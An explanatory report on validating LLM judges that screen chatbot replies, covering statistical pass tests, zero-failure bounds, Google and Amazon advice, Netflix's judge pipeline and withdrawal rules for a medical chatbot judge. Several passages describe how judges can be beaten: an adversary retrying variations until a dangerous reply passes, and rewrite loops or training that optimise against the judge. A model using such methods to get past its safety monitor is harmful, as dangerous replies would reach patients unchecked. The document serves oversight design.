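A developer may not need to know a chatbot's exact failure rate if there is good evidence that it is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this that uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge verdicts. The developer assumes that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and approves the chatbot only if the judge flags too few replies for that assumption to be plausible.

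Suppose the limit is 5%. Experts label 500 replies and find ten dangerous ones, of which the judge catches eight. It also flags 49 of the 490 safe replies. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, this judge should flag 13.5% of replies:

expected flags = 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 0.135

The developer then runs the judge on 10,000 new replies. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the chatbot would pass with fewer than about 1,294 flags. Because those rates are estimated from only 500 labels, the test lowers the cutoff to about 1,107. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would get about 1,140 flags and fail, even though its failure rate is well below the 5% limit.

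The 500 labels alone would have been enough to approve the chatbot, because an ordinary test at the same 5% error level allows up to 16 dangerous replies in 500 and the experts found 10. The judge helps only if it is accurate enough, and Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions. If the judge had flagged 1% of safe replies instead of 10%, the chatbot would have passed, with about 258 flags against a limit of about 365.

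The method guarantees that a chatbot at or above the limit passes with a probability no higher than a chosen level, here 5%. A poor judge therefore makes the test more likely to reject safe chatbots, but not more likely to approve dangerous ones. This guarantee requires both sets of replies to be independent random samples from the same population. The limit also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when the judge's detection rate is estimated from only ten dangerous replies.

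### No failures in 300 cases

If the experts find no failures in 300 independent cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

The limit applies only to the population that the cases came from. If the 300 cases are replies that the judge passed and none is dangerous, fewer than about 1% of passed replies are dangerous. This could be true even if the judge passes everything, because the chatbot may rarely give dangerous advice. To show that the judge misses fewer than 1% of dangerous replies, the developer needs 300 dangerous replies. If 1% of live replies are dangerous, experts would have to read about 30,000 to find 300.

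Writing dangerous replies to test a judge takes less work than finding real ones, but the written replies may differ from those the judge would see in use. For example, MagicSchool's revised judges caught every severe failure that the company wrote, but Rohlfs and colleagues report that eight of the 21 judges flagged 0.00% of its main set of test cases, so those eight might miss milder faults.

The developer must also use the 300 cases only once, and test each revision of the judge on new ones. Someone who rewrites the judge's instructions after each failure and tries the same cases again will eventually reach zero failures, whatever the judge's true failure rate.

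A limit on the judge's failure rate for ordinary replies doesn't cover an opponent who adapts to the judge. Suppose the judge passes only 0.5% of dangerous replies, well within the limit. Someone who tries 1,000 independent variations of a dangerous request has a 99% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply past the judge, and can then reuse the variation that worked. Every later attempt may succeed, even though the failure rate on ordinary replies is still 0.5%.

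The calculation fails because it assumes that cases are chosen independently of the judge's mistakes, while the opponent looks for those mistakes. Testing more random cases would lower the 0.5% estimate or make it more precise, but would not show that the judge has no exploitable weakness. Training a model against the judge creates the same problem, even without a malicious user. Having people try to break the judge can reveal some weaknesses, and limiting repeated attempts makes the rest harder to find, but neither measure gives a 95% guarantee.

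### What companies advise

Google published advice on auditing AI judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Score the same output several times and measure how much the results vary.
- Compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected statistic.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and compare at least two models on the same output.

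The first two checks would reveal unstable and overly lenient judges. Judge B could pass all three if the experts were as hurried as the annotator. Google suggests that comparing models can help spot deterioration without immediate human review, but models that share a weakness can keep agreeing as they get worse. In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

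*Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, on Google's Chrome for Developers site, tells developers to refine a judge's instructions on one set of human-labelled examples and then test the judge on new inputs. *Build an expert judge*, on the same site, suggests having a second expert audit some of the first expert's labels. A developer with only one expert can have that person relabel a random 10% of the examples a week later without seeing the earlier labels. If the two sets of labels differ, the criterion may be unclear.

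It also suggests having a model write the first labels and reasons, which experts then correct. This saves time but makes the experts' labels less independent. The method is reasonable for drafting examples, but the final test set needs labels from experts who haven't seen a model's verdict.

### How Netflix validated its judges

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of judges in commercial use. Netflix generates short messages that explain why it recommends a title, for example that the title resembles something the member has watched. Three judges each check one condition that every message must meet.

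The company began with about 900 messages that people had labelled, 54% of them as failures. Experts wrote some of the messages to cover known faults, a model wrote others meant as borderline cases, and the rest came from the system that generates the messages. Raters explained every failure in writing. Kong and colleagues point out that results on this deliberately difficult set can't be used to estimate how common faults are in live use.

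Netflix tuned each judge's instructions automatically, giving three times as much weight to catching bad messages as to passing good ones. The tuning also used cases where the judge and the rater both failed a message, but for different reasons. Another model checked whether the reasons matched, and people agreed with it on 98.6% of 300 pairs. Tuning on reasons as well as verdicts helped the judges catch more bad messages than tuning on verdicts alone on two of the three conditions. On the third, the original instructions already left little room for improvement.

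The judges' reasons matter because the generator uses them to rewrite messages that fail, up to three times each. Netflix drops any message that still fails. More than 75% of messages eventually passed.

This loop puts the judges under optimisation pressure. If a judge passed 10% of bad messages and its mistakes were independent, at least one of four bad drafts would pass 34% of the time. The rewrites probably improve many messages, but we can't tell from a rising pass rate how much of the rise is real improvement. To find out, people would have to rate the messages that passed only after a rewrite.

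Kong and colleagues also report a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and nobody escalated a complaint about quality. This supports Netflix's decision to show the explanations, but it is weaker evidence about the judges, because no group saw explanations that the judges hadn't checked. Kong and colleagues report how much the judges improved over their original instructions but keep the conditions confidential, so outsiders can't check whether those conditions capture what members want.

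### Sampling after launch

The Netflix team adds about 300 newly rated messages a week to its labelled set during tests. If agreement between the judges and people falls too far, the system starts retuning the judges, and a person reviews the change before it takes effect.

A medical developer could copy this schedule but would need to choose the sample carefully. If 0.2% of the replies that a judge passes are dangerous, a random sample of 300 has only about a 45% chance of including one. If the rate rose to 1%, the sample would contain three on average. The developer could notice such a change sooner by sampling replies about drug combinations more heavily, then weighting the results to match ordinary traffic. The sample should also include replies that the judge fails, since a rise in false alarms would otherwise go unnoticed.

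A change in the judge's pass rate is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Kong and colleagues interpret a lasting fall in the pass rate for first drafts as a sign that the generator has got worse, but a similar fall at MagicSchool came from an upgrade to the model behind the judge. To tell the two apart, a developer can keep a fixed set of replies and have the judge grade them again every day. If its verdicts on these replies change, the judge has changed, but if they stay the same while the live pass rate falls, the chatbot or its patients have probably changed.

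Some changes should lead to validating the judge again, even if the pass rate stays the same. The clearest case is a new model behind the judge (Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). New instructions for the judge, a new version of the chatbot, a clinic with different patients and a change in medical advice can each undermine one of the four claims.

The developer doesn't always have to repeat every test. If medical advice changes, old results on tone and formatting still hold, but pharmacists have to check the affected labels and verdicts. But if the judge runs on a new model, the developer has to renew the evidence for every claim that depends on its verdicts.

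The argument for using a judge should also say when to withdraw it. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a system that sets such conditions for the models under evaluation. A model starts in a test zone and enters service only after it meets set thresholds and a person approves it. If its scores later fall below a threshold, the system suspends it until someone has investigated. Applying the same procedure to the judge would require scores from people, because a judge that has become too lenient would give the models high scores and never trigger its own suspension.

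For the medical judge, the developer might withdraw it if pharmacists find two or more dangerous replies among the 300 passed replies in any week. If 0.1% of passed replies were dangerous, this would happen by chance in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If 1% were dangerous, it would happen in about 80% of weeks. A single reply that could have killed a patient might justify withdrawal whatever the rate.

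The clinic also needs a safe alternative in case it has to withdraw the judge. If it only switches the judge off, every dangerous reply will reach a patient. The chatbot could instead stop answering questions about medicines until pharmacists have tested a new judge, or send those questions directly to pharmacists. The clinic should check that it has enough pharmacists for at least one of these plans before it relies on the judge.
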